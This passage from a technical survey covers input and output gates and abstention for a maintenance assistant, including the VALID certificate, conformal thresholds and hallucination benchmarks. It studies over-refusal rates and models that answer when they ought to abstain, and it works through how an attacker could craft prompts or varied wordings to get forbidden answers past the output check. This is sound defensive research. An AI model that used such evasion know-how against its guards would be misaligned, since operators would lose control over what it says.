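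The transitions add information. A simpler version that only checked whether features or pairs had appeared in permitted texts had an average AUROC of 84% for single features and 92% for pairs. More elaborate sequence models did no better than counting pairs.

Shaheen and Mendelson tested the gate on Google's Gemma 2 models and compared it with the likelihood ratio. In the far tests, the permitted texts were newsgroup posts and the outside texts came from other collections. In the near tests, the permitted and outside texts came from the same collection. The table gives results for the model with two billion weights. FPR95 here is apparently the share of permitted texts refused when the gate detects 95% of outside ones.

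| Test | Transitions: AUROC | Transitions: FPR95 | Ratio: AUROC | Ratio: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far: short film-review sentences | 97.8% | 11.0% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Far: long film reviews | 91.7% | 62.4% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Near: news subjects (AG News, average of four tests) | 92% | 36% | 77% | 73% |
| Near: assistant requests (SNIPS) | 97.0% | 15.3% | 97.5% | 15.3% |
| Near: 150 fine-grained intents (CLINC150) | 73.9% | 83.3% | 86.6% | 56.1% |

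The likelihood ratio was better in every far test, but the transition gate was much better at separating news subjects. This may be because tuning on one subject also made the model more familiar with news writing in general, which weakens the ratio. On long film reviews, the transition gate had an AUROC of 91.7%, but it would have to refuse 62% of permitted texts to catch 95% of the reviews.

CLINC150 contains requests with 150 purposes, or intents, from banking to mechanical instructions, and a set of requests that match none of them. With all 150 intents permitted, the gate on the smaller model would have to refuse 83% of permitted requests to catch 95% of those outside the intents. With a nine-billion-weight model, the share of permitted requests refused fell to 48%, which is still unusable for most purposes. The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve, another measure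 of detection, of 0.0127 for the smaller model. That figure is hard to reconcile with the model's AUROC and may be an error, but the 83% refusal rate is enough to show that the gate failed.

Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features are too coarse for such specific intents. Together, the 150 varied intents activate so many features that an outside request may produce few unusual pairs. The maintenance assistant covers a narrower subject, so the gate might recognise a medical question as outside the domain. It would probably miss a question about the Mark 2, because questions about the Mark 2 and Mark 3 should activate nearly the same features, and averaging over tokens dilutes the effect of a single digit.

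Some apparent errors came from the labels. When business news was the permitted subject, the gate accepted articles labelled as science and technology that were mostly about technology companies' earnings. No detector can determine whether such articles belong in the domain, so that decision needs a written ruling.

### When detection can be learned

A gate trained only on permitted inputs has to infer where the permitted region ends. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when this is possible. If α is now the share of inputs from outside, a gate's error rate is

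R(α) = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

For a scope gate, R_in is the false-rejection rate and R_out is the false-acceptance rate. Detection is learnable if some training method, given enough permitted examples, brings the expected error as close as desired to the lowest achievable. The same method must do this for every pair of permitted and outside distributions under consideration.

A gate generally can't learn to detect inputs from outside the domain if the distributions inside and outside it overlap, meaning that the same input can come from either. For example, mechanics working on a Mark 2 and a Mark 3 can both type "What is the wheel-nut torque?" If every question were like this and 10% came from outside the domain, the best gate would accept everything and be wrong 10% of the time. If 90% came from outside, the best gate would refuse everything, with the same error rate. Permitted examples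 don't reveal which case applies, however many there are, so a gate that learned to accept everything would be wrong 90% of the time in the second case. Asking the mechanic for the serial number would help.

Detection can be impossible even when permitted and outside inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for gates of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the result to every kind of gate, even when the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. Any finite set of permitted examples leaves gaps, and the examples do not show whether a gap contains permitted or outside inputs.

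A gate can solve this problem if no outside input comes within some distance d of a permitted one. The gate accepts an input only if it lies within d of a permitted training example. It then makes no false acceptances, and its false rejections decline as new examples fill the gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is learnable in this case. However, the number of examples needed can be enormous. If ten examples are enough to cover the range of one measurement, covering every combination of ten measurements could take ten billion.

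Fang and colleagues also showed that detection is learnable with large enough neural networks if there is no overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the second condition, but there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels, so the result is of little practical help. Fang, Li and colleagues proved similar limits when success is measured by AUROC in a longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

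These theorems rule out a method that works for every domain, but they don't show that a particular gate will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties that make detection easier, such as wide gaps between permitted and outside inputs. A developer who trains a gate only on permitted inputs can therefore reasonably expect it to catch inputs that are very different from them. To catch outside inputs that resemble permitted ones, the developer needs examples of outside inputs, an explicit rule, or information that the input doesn't contain.

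### Snow and unknown vehicles

For the image model, snow and an unknown vehicle are different detection problems. A tank in snow looks unfamiliar, but "tank" is still the right label. Researchers call this a covariate shift. A vehicle that isn't on the model's list of labels is a semantic shift, because no label is right even if the picture is clear. A gate should always decline the unknown vehicle, but it should decline the snowy tank only if the domain excludes snow or the model performs badly in it.

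Snow is also easier to detect than an unknown vehicle. The brigade can check the date, the weather report and the whole picture, and snow usually affects many pictures at once. Suppose snow lowers the average score by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC for single pictures is only 64%. The average of 100 independent pictures varies one-tenth as much, so the same drop is five standard deviations and easy to detect. Pictures from one flight resemble each other, so the real gain is smaller, but it can still be large. An unknown vehicle may appear in a single picture on an ordinary summer day, when neither the weather report nor the averages help.

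A single threshold can therefore cause both wrong refusals and wrong acceptances. If developers set it using summer pictures, the gate may refuse listed tanks in snow and accept an unlisted armoured vehicle in clear weather. Testers should report results separately for listed and unlisted vehicles, in both clear weather and snow.

The image results described here are a poor guide to how a gate would perform on those tests, because they date from 2016 to 2020 and use small photographs, and many of the outside sets differ from the permitted one in both subject and style. A gate may also refuse many pictures that the model handles correctly, as the position check did in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment. Testers should therefore compare the model's accuracy on the pictures the gate accepts with its accuracy on those it refuses. If the model labels the refused snowy tanks correctly, the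 brigade has evidence for widening the domain to include snow.

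## Bounding the probability of an out-of-domain answer

Tests of a scope gate cover only the inputs that testers tried, and an opponent can type something else. Emde, Paren and colleagues (*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, 2025) looked for a limit on the probability of an out-of-domain answer that holds for every possible prompt, including prompts written to defeat the system. Their method checks the answer instead of the question, using a likelihood ratio like those used as detectors.

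### A certificate for each answer

Let M(y | x) be the probability that the whole system, including its checks, replies to prompt x with the exact text y. An atomic certificate for y is a number ε_y such that

M(y | x) ≤ ε_y, for every prompt x

A domain certificate covers a set F of forbidden answers with a single number ε:

M(y | x) ≤ ε, for every prompt x and every answer y in F

Every system meets both definitions if the bound is 1, so a certificate is informative only when the bound is small. The bound should be large for permitted answers, so that it doesn't prevent the system from giving them.

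F need not contain everything outside the domain. Emde and colleagues suggest deciding what to include by asking whether anyone would have a motive to extract an answer and whether it could do harm. Developers of a medical assistant could leave out "The sky is blue" repeated three times, because nobody would have a motive to extract it and it could do no harm. They should include advice on tax fraud, and perhaps love poems, since requests for poetry could increase computing costs. For the maintenance assistant, F would include answers about medical treatment and about settings for the unapproved Mark 2.

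### The VALID algorithm

Emde and colleagues obtain certificates with an algorithm called VALID, which combines a large general model, L, with a much smaller guide model, G. Developers train G from scratch on text from the domain. G scores the answer without taking the prompt as input.

1. L writes an answer y, N tokens long, to prompt x.
2. Software multiplies the token probabilities to get L(y | x), the probability that L writes y in reply to x, and G(y), the probability that G writes y.
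3. The system releases the answer if log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T attempts in all. If every attempt fails, the system declines.

Developers choose the threshold k. At k = 2, L's probability may exceed G's by a factor of up to 2², or 4, per token on average. The limit is proportional to N because the log ratio tends to grow with the length of the answer.

This procedure guarantees that

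M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

To see why, consider one attempt and one particular answer y. If the ratio is over the limit, the system never releases y in reply to this prompt, so the probability is zero. If it is within the limit, rearranging the test gives L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y), where L(y | x) is the probability that L proposes y. Either way, one attempt produces y with a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and T attempts produce it with at most T times that. An attacker who controls the prompt x can't raise this bound, because x doesn't appear in it and the attacker has no influence on k, T or G(y).

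Suppose L assigns a probability of 0.1 to each token of two answers, one permitted and one forbidden, while G assigns 0.05 to each token of the permitted answer and 0.01 to each token of the forbidden one. The table uses N = 20, k = 2 and T = 1.

| | Permitted answer | Forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| L's probability for the whole answer | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| log₂(L/G) | 20 | 66 |
| Limit, kN | 40 | 40 |
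| Result for this prompt | Released | Rejected |
| Bound for any prompt | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻²⁸ |

The bound on the permitted answer is far above L's probability for it, so the bound does not restrict that answer, while the bound on the forbidden answer is about eight orders of magnitude below L's probability for it.

An attacker who wants that forbidden answer would usually try to make L more likely to write it, for example by telling L to repeat a sentence. But this raises the ratio, so the system still rejects the answer. To get the answer accepted, the attacker must find a prompt that makes L less likely to write it. At a probability of 0.04 per token, the ratio is exactly at the limit and the answer passes, but L writes all 20 tokens with a probability of only 0.04²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸.

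The same rule can also reject good answers. When a mechanic asks for a torque setting and L has the manual page in its prompt, L may give each token a probability of 0.9. G is not given the question, so it might give each token only 0.05. The log ratio is then about 4.2 per token, and the system rejects a correct answer at k = 2. Raising k to 4.2 would let the answer through but loosen the bound on the forbidden answer from about 10⁻²⁸ to about 10⁻¹⁵.

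### Results on medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions. For the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights. G had 184 million weights and was trained first on about 200,000 medical questions and answers from PubMedQA, then on L's replies to such questions. The forbidden sample consisted of answers from the non-medical categories of SQuAD, a general question-answering collection.

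Using the ratio with the best threshold for detection, the system rejected 99% of the outside answers and 1% of the permitted ones. A domain certificate leads to more false rejections because developers must lower k until even the worst answer in the forbidden sample meets the limit. For a certificate of 10⁻⁵ with a single attempt, false rejections rose to 15%.

The researchers also measured the effect on the benchmark score on PubMedQA. They counted a question as correct only if L chose the right option and the check accepted the reference answer written out in full.

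| Certificate on the forbidden sample | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Applying the first certificate lost about 9% of the questions that L would have got right, and applying the second lost about 35%. This score doesn't measure whether L's own written answers would pass the check.

Results were much worse on a second benchmark, medical questions from MMLU, the exam collection that OffTopicEval also used. The score was 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute this to differences between the exam answers and the text they used to train G, and expect that training G on similar answers would help. The maintenance assistant could have the same problem if G were trained on printed manuals and L replied in a conversational style.

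Allowing L more attempts prevents some false rejections. Five attempts roughly halved the false-rejection rate at most thresholds and multiplied the bound by only five. However, they also give L five chances to produce an out-of-domain answer that passes. Extra attempts help little if L writes nearly the same answer every time.

The certificates varied greatly. In one analysis of out-of-domain answers that L had generated, with k set for 10% false rejections, the median bound was 33 orders of magnitude below L's ordinary probability of writing the answer, but for a tenth of the answers it was at least eight orders of magnitude above. Those looser bounds could still be of some use against an attacker who raises L's probability well beyond its ordinary level, but they don't improve on L's normal behaviour.

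### Whether "once per year" follows

Emde and colleagues give the example of a system that handles ten requests a second and whose operator can tolerate one out-of-domain answer from a test set per year. For this system, they recommend a certificate of about 10⁻⁹.

Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year. With a bound of 10⁻⁹ per request, any one forbidden answer would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average, so the claim is right for a single answer, but it doesn't follow for a set. If the test set contains 1,000 answers, the certificate allows up to 315 appearances a year in total, and the operator would need a bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹² on each answer to keep the total to one.

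The set of all forbidden answers is vastly larger, since changing one word makes a new answer. A reply with 30 places where either of two words fits has more than a billion versions. If each has a probability just under 10⁻⁹, the system could give one of them almost every time without violating its certificate.

The worked example can fail in the same way. Suppose an attacker gets L to write forbidden text with 25 equally likely choices for every token, each with a probability of 0.04, and G gives each of those choices a probability of 0.01. All 25²⁰ possible answers pass the check. Each has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸, as the certificate guarantees, but their probabilities add up to 1. This is an extreme case, because ordinary prose doesn't offer 25 equally good choices at every token, but an attacker can easily ask a model to vary its wording.

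Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the total would require adding the bounds for every answer in F, which they call intractable because F is so large and hard to describe. Sampling from G avoids having to list F, but the numbers are still hopeless. For answers of N tokens, the bounds add up to

2^(kN) · T · G(F_N)

where G(F_N) is the total probability that G gives to forbidden answers of that length. With N = 20, k = 2 and T = 1, the multiplier is about a trillion. Keeping the total below 10⁻⁵ would require G(F_N) to be below about 10⁻¹⁷, and confirming that with 95% confidence would take more than 10¹⁷ samples from G without a single forbidden answer.

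### Answers that the guide misjudges

A domain certificate also depends on which forbidden answers the developers checked. If they check 1,000 and draw another in the same way, there is about a 1 in 1,001 chance that its bound is higher than all the others. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker, who won't draw answers in the same way. In the medical test, the researchers removed outside answers that could also have been medical, such as "10 million people every year", and concentrated on answers of at least ten tokens. That made the labels cleaner but left out many of the hardest cases. Short answers are hard because the bound shrinks as answers get longer. With the forbidden answer's figures from the example, the bound is about 10⁻²⁸ for 20 tokens but about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for three.

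Emde and colleagues use a tax assistant to illustrate another weakness. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often a tax report is due, but a bad answer to one about how often to shower. G receives the same three words in both cases, so it may accept the bad answer. As a remedy, they suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

The log-ratio limit may not block answers about the Mark 2 truck. Suppose L generates a 20-token sentence that names the Mark 2, and 19 of the tokens each have an acceptable log ratio of 1. G was trained only on text about Marks 1 and 3, so it gives the token "2" a probability of 0.0001, while L gives it 0.9. That token adds about 13 to the log ratio, for a total of 32, which is still under the limit of 40. A rule that searches the answer for "Mark 2" would catch it.

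VALID can also release a wrong answer about an approved truck, because G may be unable to tell a true sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning.

### Later attempts to improve the guarantee

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, tried to build a better guide. They argue that a model trained from scratch on limited text can't reliably separate answers that share a style and vocabulary. Their method, PRISM, starts with Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about one billion weights, and trains it further on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 others. One version minimises

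−(average of log G(y) over permitted answers) + (average of log G(y) over outside answers)

so it raises G's probability for the first group and lowers it for the second. Another version turns the guide into a classifier. The researchers report that these two versions rejected outside answers better than VALID and gave tighter bounds.

PRISM would let developers of the maintenance assistant include Mark 2 answers among the outside examples. But VALID's guide gives forbidden text a low probability partly because it was never trained on anything like it, whereas PRISM's guide starts with general knowledge and must learn from examples what to reject. In the classifier version, G(y) is a score instead of a probability. The proof of the bound works for any positive score, but the scores needn't add up to one, so the bounds are even less help in limiting the total probability of out-of-domain answers.

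*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that does limit the total probability of an out-of-domain answer. The algorithm uses several models and assumes that some number s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it picks a model at random, generates an answer from it, and computes the probability that each model would produce that answer. It releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all. If three models give 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and s is 2, the chance of release is 0.015 / 0.02, or 75%. The algorithm never releases an answer that only one model could produce. After R rounds without a release, it declines to answer.

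For any set of unsafe answers, the system's probability of producing one is at most R times the average for the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds. If those models leave the domain 0.1% of the time on some prompt, a system that runs ten rounds will leave it at most 1% of the time. The limit depends on how safe the models are, and a prompt that makes all of them fail will also make the system fail. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in the exact answers they would write, so the system may often decline to answer. Their experiments used artificial distributions and generated images.

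In principle, a developer could apply this algorithm to L and G with s = 1, which would limit the total to R times the probability that G writes something forbidden. But the permitted answer in the worked example would then have only about a 1 in 500,000 chance of release per proposal. VALID avoids this by letting L's probability exceed G's by a factor of up to 2^(kN), which is also why its bounds don't add up to a useful total.

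*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up to consensus sampling, identifies models that are unsafe for a particular task, excludes them from the group's decision, and claims a proof that the risk stays within a controllable threshold. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives up the promise about every prompt and instead uses labelled examples to limit the share of malicious requests that a language model misses when it acts as a gate. Like the limit from 299 successful trials, this one applies to the overall rate. It holds only for requests drawn from the same distribution as the examples, and a change in the users, the attacks or the gate's model can invalidate it. It also does not cover attackers who adapt to the gate.

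For a workshop with honest mechanics, that kind of statistical limit is probably more useful than VALID, because it applies to how often the assistant leaves its domain. VALID is a better fit when strangers can reach the system and the operator is worried about particular long answers, such as a passage from a restricted document. VALID also requires L's token probabilities, which an operator can compute for an open-weight model but may not be able to get from a commercial service.

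## Making the model decline questions it cannot answer

A scope gate does not help when a permitted question exceeds the model's competence. Suppose a mechanic asks for the torque setting of a part that only the military version of the Mark 3 has. The truck, the manual edition and the type of question are all approved, so the gate should accept the question, but the model may not give the correct figure. It should then abstain, which means declining because its answer is too likely to be wrong. To do this, the system must estimate how likely each answer is to be right and decline when the estimate is below a set threshold.

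### Choosing the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, studied classifiers with a second function, g, which is 1 when the program should answer and 0 when it should decline. Two numbers describe such a system:

coverage = P( g(X) = 1 )

selective risk = P( f(X) is wrong, given that g(X) = 1 )

The selection function g, which decides whether the model answers, usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered. It also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers if the score is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Plotting error against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. With a useless score the curve is flat, because the removed answers are wrong as often as the ones kept. An organisation can fix the highest error rate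 it will accept and look for the greatest coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes fixing the coverage and looking for the lowest error rate, which suits a workshop whose supervisor has time for only 20 declined questions a day.

If the organisation knows how much harm a wrong answer does and how much a right one helps, it can calculate the threshold with the rule for the lowest acceptable accuracy, which also applies to single answers. The system should give an answer only if the probability that it is right exceeds (v + c) / (b + c), where b is again the benefit of a right answer, c the harm from a wrong one and v the value of the fallback. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good and the fallback is worth nothing, the threshold is 90%. If looking up the figure in the manual delivers half the benefit of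 a right answer, the threshold rises to 95%.

The next table uses invented figures for 1,000 permitted maintenance questions. The model is 99% confident on 500 of them, 95% on 200, 80% on 150 and 40% on 150, and its accuracy in each group equals its confidence. The score in the last column adds one point for each right answer and subtracts nine for each wrong one.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Passed to a person | Points |
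|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 135 | 13.5% | 0 | −350 |
| 70% | 85% | 45 | 5.3% | 150 | 400 |
| 90% | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | 300 | 550 |
| 98% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 500 | 450 |

At the 90% threshold, only 2.1% of the answers are wrong, because the threshold sets the minimum confidence and most answers are well above it. Raising it to 98% prevents ten more errors, but the model also declines 190 questions it would have answered correctly.

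This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If the model reported 95% confidence on the 150 questions where it is right 40% of the time, it would answer them too under the 90% threshold, and its score would fall from 550 points to −200.

### Sources of confidence

The confidence estimate that needs the least extra computation uses the token probabilities that a language model already computes. Multiplying them penalises long answers, as it does long questions, and gives the probability of only one exact wording. "85 Nm" and "Tighten it to 85 newton metres" mean the same thing but share the probability between them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) compared this kind of score with one based on agreement between repeated answers. It reported that the agreement score led to far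 fewer refusals on a dataset with long answers, while the two did about equally well on short answers.

Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), stated confidence is usually lower for false answers than for correct ones, but it is often still high. For one DeepSeek configuration, average stated confidence was nearly identical for false and correct answers.

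Newer models still have this problem. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well six models, including two from the GPT-6 family, could judge whether texts contained hallucinations. On one type of hallucination, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time, and its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 31 percentage points. Developers can correct consistent overconfidence by adjusting the scores, but this does not help when the scores fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Luna's scores had an AUROC of only 67% for this separation, against 73% for the best models in the test.

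Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, measures agreement in meaning. Software asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and in the simplest version computes

H = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

where qₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten attempts all give 85 Nm, in whatever wording, H is 0. If nine give 85 and one gives 90, H is 0.33, and if five different figures appear twice each, it is 1.61. The system declines when H is above a threshold. The drawback is that every question now costs ten answers.

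OATML's post on its method, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), notes that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every kind of error. The method targets only answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that it won't catch consistent mistakes. If the army has changed a torque setting since the model was trained, all ten attempts may give the old figure, in which case H will be 0.

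*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) found that average semantic entropy ranged only from about 1.07 to 1.37 across five models that reason about chemistry, while their fabrication rates varied several-fold. A buyer therefore shouldn't use semantic entropy to choose between models. It may still help separate a single model's good answers from its bad ones, because the finding only compares models with one another.

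A probe, the small network that some scope gates use to read a model's internal activity, can also estimate whether an answer will be right. Models seem to hold information that a probe can use for this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem has a solution, yet often fail to say when it has none. But a probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and one trained on impossible mathematics problems may not detect that the model never learned a particular torque setting.

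### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods take an existing confidence score and set its threshold so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes how this works for language models. Developers collect n calibration questions with known answers, drawn from the same distribution as the questions the system will later receive. The system declines any question whose score is below λ. In the standard procedure, developers choose the lowest λ for which

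(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where W(λ) is the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at that threshold and α is the permitted error rate. With 499 questions and a limit of 2%, at most nine wrong answers are allowed.

This works because, if the next real question comes from the same source as the other 499, each of the 500 is equally likely to be the new one. The system gets at most ten of the 500 wrong, even if the new one is among them, so the chance that it gets the new one wrong is at most 10/500, or 2%.

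That 2% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers half the questions, up to 4% of its answers may be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead limit the share of answers that are wrong, which is closer to what a mechanic cares about.

Both kinds of guarantee fail when the questions in use stop resembling those used for calibration. Suppose that developers calibrated the assistant on Marks 1 and 3, and a unit with Mark 2 trucks starts to use it without stating the variant. The model's score passes the threshold on 60% of the Mark 2 questions, and 70% of those answers are wrong, so it answers 42% of all Mark 2 questions wrongly. If they make up a tenth of the total, the overall rate is

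0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 42% = 6%

which is three times the promised limit. More calibration questions about Marks 1 and 3 wouldn't have helped, because they contain no information about the Mark 2.

An abstention threshold therefore can't replace a scope gate. The gate has to keep the questions similar to the calibration set, and the threshold can then handle the difficult ones. Developers also need to recalibrate the threshold after a change inside the domain, such as an amended manual.

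### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether language models decline without any such machinery. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, in six groups:

- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions whose answer has changed since the model's training
- questions of personal opinion
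- questions that lack a necessary detail
- questions whose intent is unclear

Most of the unanswerable questions in a workshop will be ones that lack a detail. In one of the researchers' examples, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at a stated dose per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. "What is the wheel-nut torque?" has the same fault if the mechanic hasn't said which truck it is. The researchers count a request for the missing detail as abstention, along with "I don't know" and answers that point out the uncertainty.

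Some of the questions were ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final sentence deleted. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. They often invented the missing detail, and their written reasoning sometimes included doubts that they left out of a definite final answer.

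Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards only a correct final answer, much like the tests that reward guessing. When they tested another model at each stage of its training, abstention fell after the stage that used this kind of reward. A system prompt listing the situations in which to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, and added few unnecessary refusals.

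The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results on reasoning are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models 6,069 robot instructions with pictures and found that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist and found that reasoning models made up more answers than other models, but that letting them reason for longer didn't increase the rate.

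In *HalluWorld* (2026), by contrast, reasoning models gave false answers 6% to 21% of the time and standard models 26% to 57%. Part of the gap may come from the test, which allowed the reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256. Even the best models were wrong about a quarter of the time when the right answer was "cannot determine". The effect of reasoning most plausibly depends on how developers trained it, as *TRAPSBench* (2026) concluded after testing models on questions about videos. Turning reasoning on made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain correctly more often, while a Qwen model expressed doubt in its reasoning but answered anyway.

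Models that take actions also have difficulty holding back when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model should act on one task and hold back on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs.

### How often current models answer wrongly

The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models. It consists of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and models must answer from memory. Each reply counts as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted. The company publishes two measures that concern wrong answers:

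hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The rate doesn't count correct answers, so a program that declined every question would score 0%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

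The net score is harder to game, but it deducts only as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The next table compares two of the leading models. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and the last column deducts nine points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at nine to one |
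|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about +18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 | about −130 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model, and the net scores are fairly close. But for an organisation that loses nine times as much from an error as it gains from a right answer, Carbon would be useful on these questions and Fable 5.1 would do serious harm. Fable 5.1 might decline more often if an operator told it about the higher penalty. The last column therefore describes the models as tested.

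Models have improved quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, and by April 2026 it listed a top score of 33. The current version of the test isn't strictly comparable because the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

A newer model isn't always more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, abstains less often than its predecessor and gives both more right and more wrong answers. The difference between the two models' net scores is within the margin of error. If a wrong answer counted nine times as much as a right one, the new model would probably score worse.

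### Answering from approved manuals

The maintenance assistant can answer from the approved manuals instead of from what the model learned in training. Software can search the manuals for passages related to the question, add them to the prompt, and instruct the model to answer only from them and cite the page. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, supplies facts that were missing from the training text. When a manual changes, a clerk can replace the page without anyone retraining the model. The mechanic can also check the answer against the cited page.

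The search can still return a page that doesn't contain the answer, and whether the model then declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no supporting text. Without an instruction to decline, they answered every question. With one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined all 100, but GPT-3.5 Turbo declined only 62. With a check outside the model, all three declined at least 98.

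A strict instruction to answer only from the supplied text can also reduce accuracy. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with this instruction. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined in all 147 runs. With passages from an ordinary search, it was about six percentage points less accurate than with no passages, because when the search failed to find the relevant text, it declined questions it could have answered from memory. The tests with and without passages needed different instructions, so the comparison is approximate. For torque settings this loss is acceptable, since the remembered figure may be out of date. Because the model follows the supplied text, an opponent who can alter the stored manuals can change its answers.

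When asked about a bolt on the Mark 3, a model is much more likely to answer from a page about the same bolt on the Mark 1 than from an irrelevant page. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested ways to tell adequate passages from inadequate ones, using invented news stories so that models could not know the answers in advance. Four methods that examined the model's answer ranked the adequate passages higher only 50% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, so examining an answer does little to show whether it came from the right page.

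It is better to compare the question with the passages before the model writes anything. *Sufficient Context* (2024) did this by asking a large language model whether the passages contained enough information to infer the answer.

Citations need checking too. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible programming requests and found that false answers came with invented version numbers, troubleshooting tables and quotations from manuals. Software should confirm that the cited page exists, covers the mechanic's variant and contains the figure. These checks would catch an invented figure, but not a real one taken from the wrong row of a table.

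### Systems that decline too often

One objection is that people will ignore an assistant that keeps declining, however good its other answers are. In the invented example, the 90% threshold sends 300 questions to a person, including 180 that the model would have answered correctly. A mechanic who gets no answer to several easy questions may go back to guessing or using a phone.

Some current models decline very often. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, asked eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question had an option to abstain and appeared in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one without it. The middle column of figures is calculated from the published results.

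| Model | Answered when the right option was present | Right among those answers | Answered when no option was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% | about 58% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.6% | about 59% | 89.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.9% | about 70% | 53.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.0% | about 92% | 25.9% |

When the right option is among the choices, Wilcox and colleagues count every refusal as a false abstention, which gives Astra a rate of 63%. That is too harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer should still decline. Astra's few answers were mostly right, while Sol answered almost everything and got about 42% of it wrong. Removing the right option made the models abstain only 5 percentage points more often on average, so their refusals depended more on a general tendency to decline than on whether the question had a valid answer. No expert reviewed the questions,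 so some answers marked wrong may reflect faults in the test.

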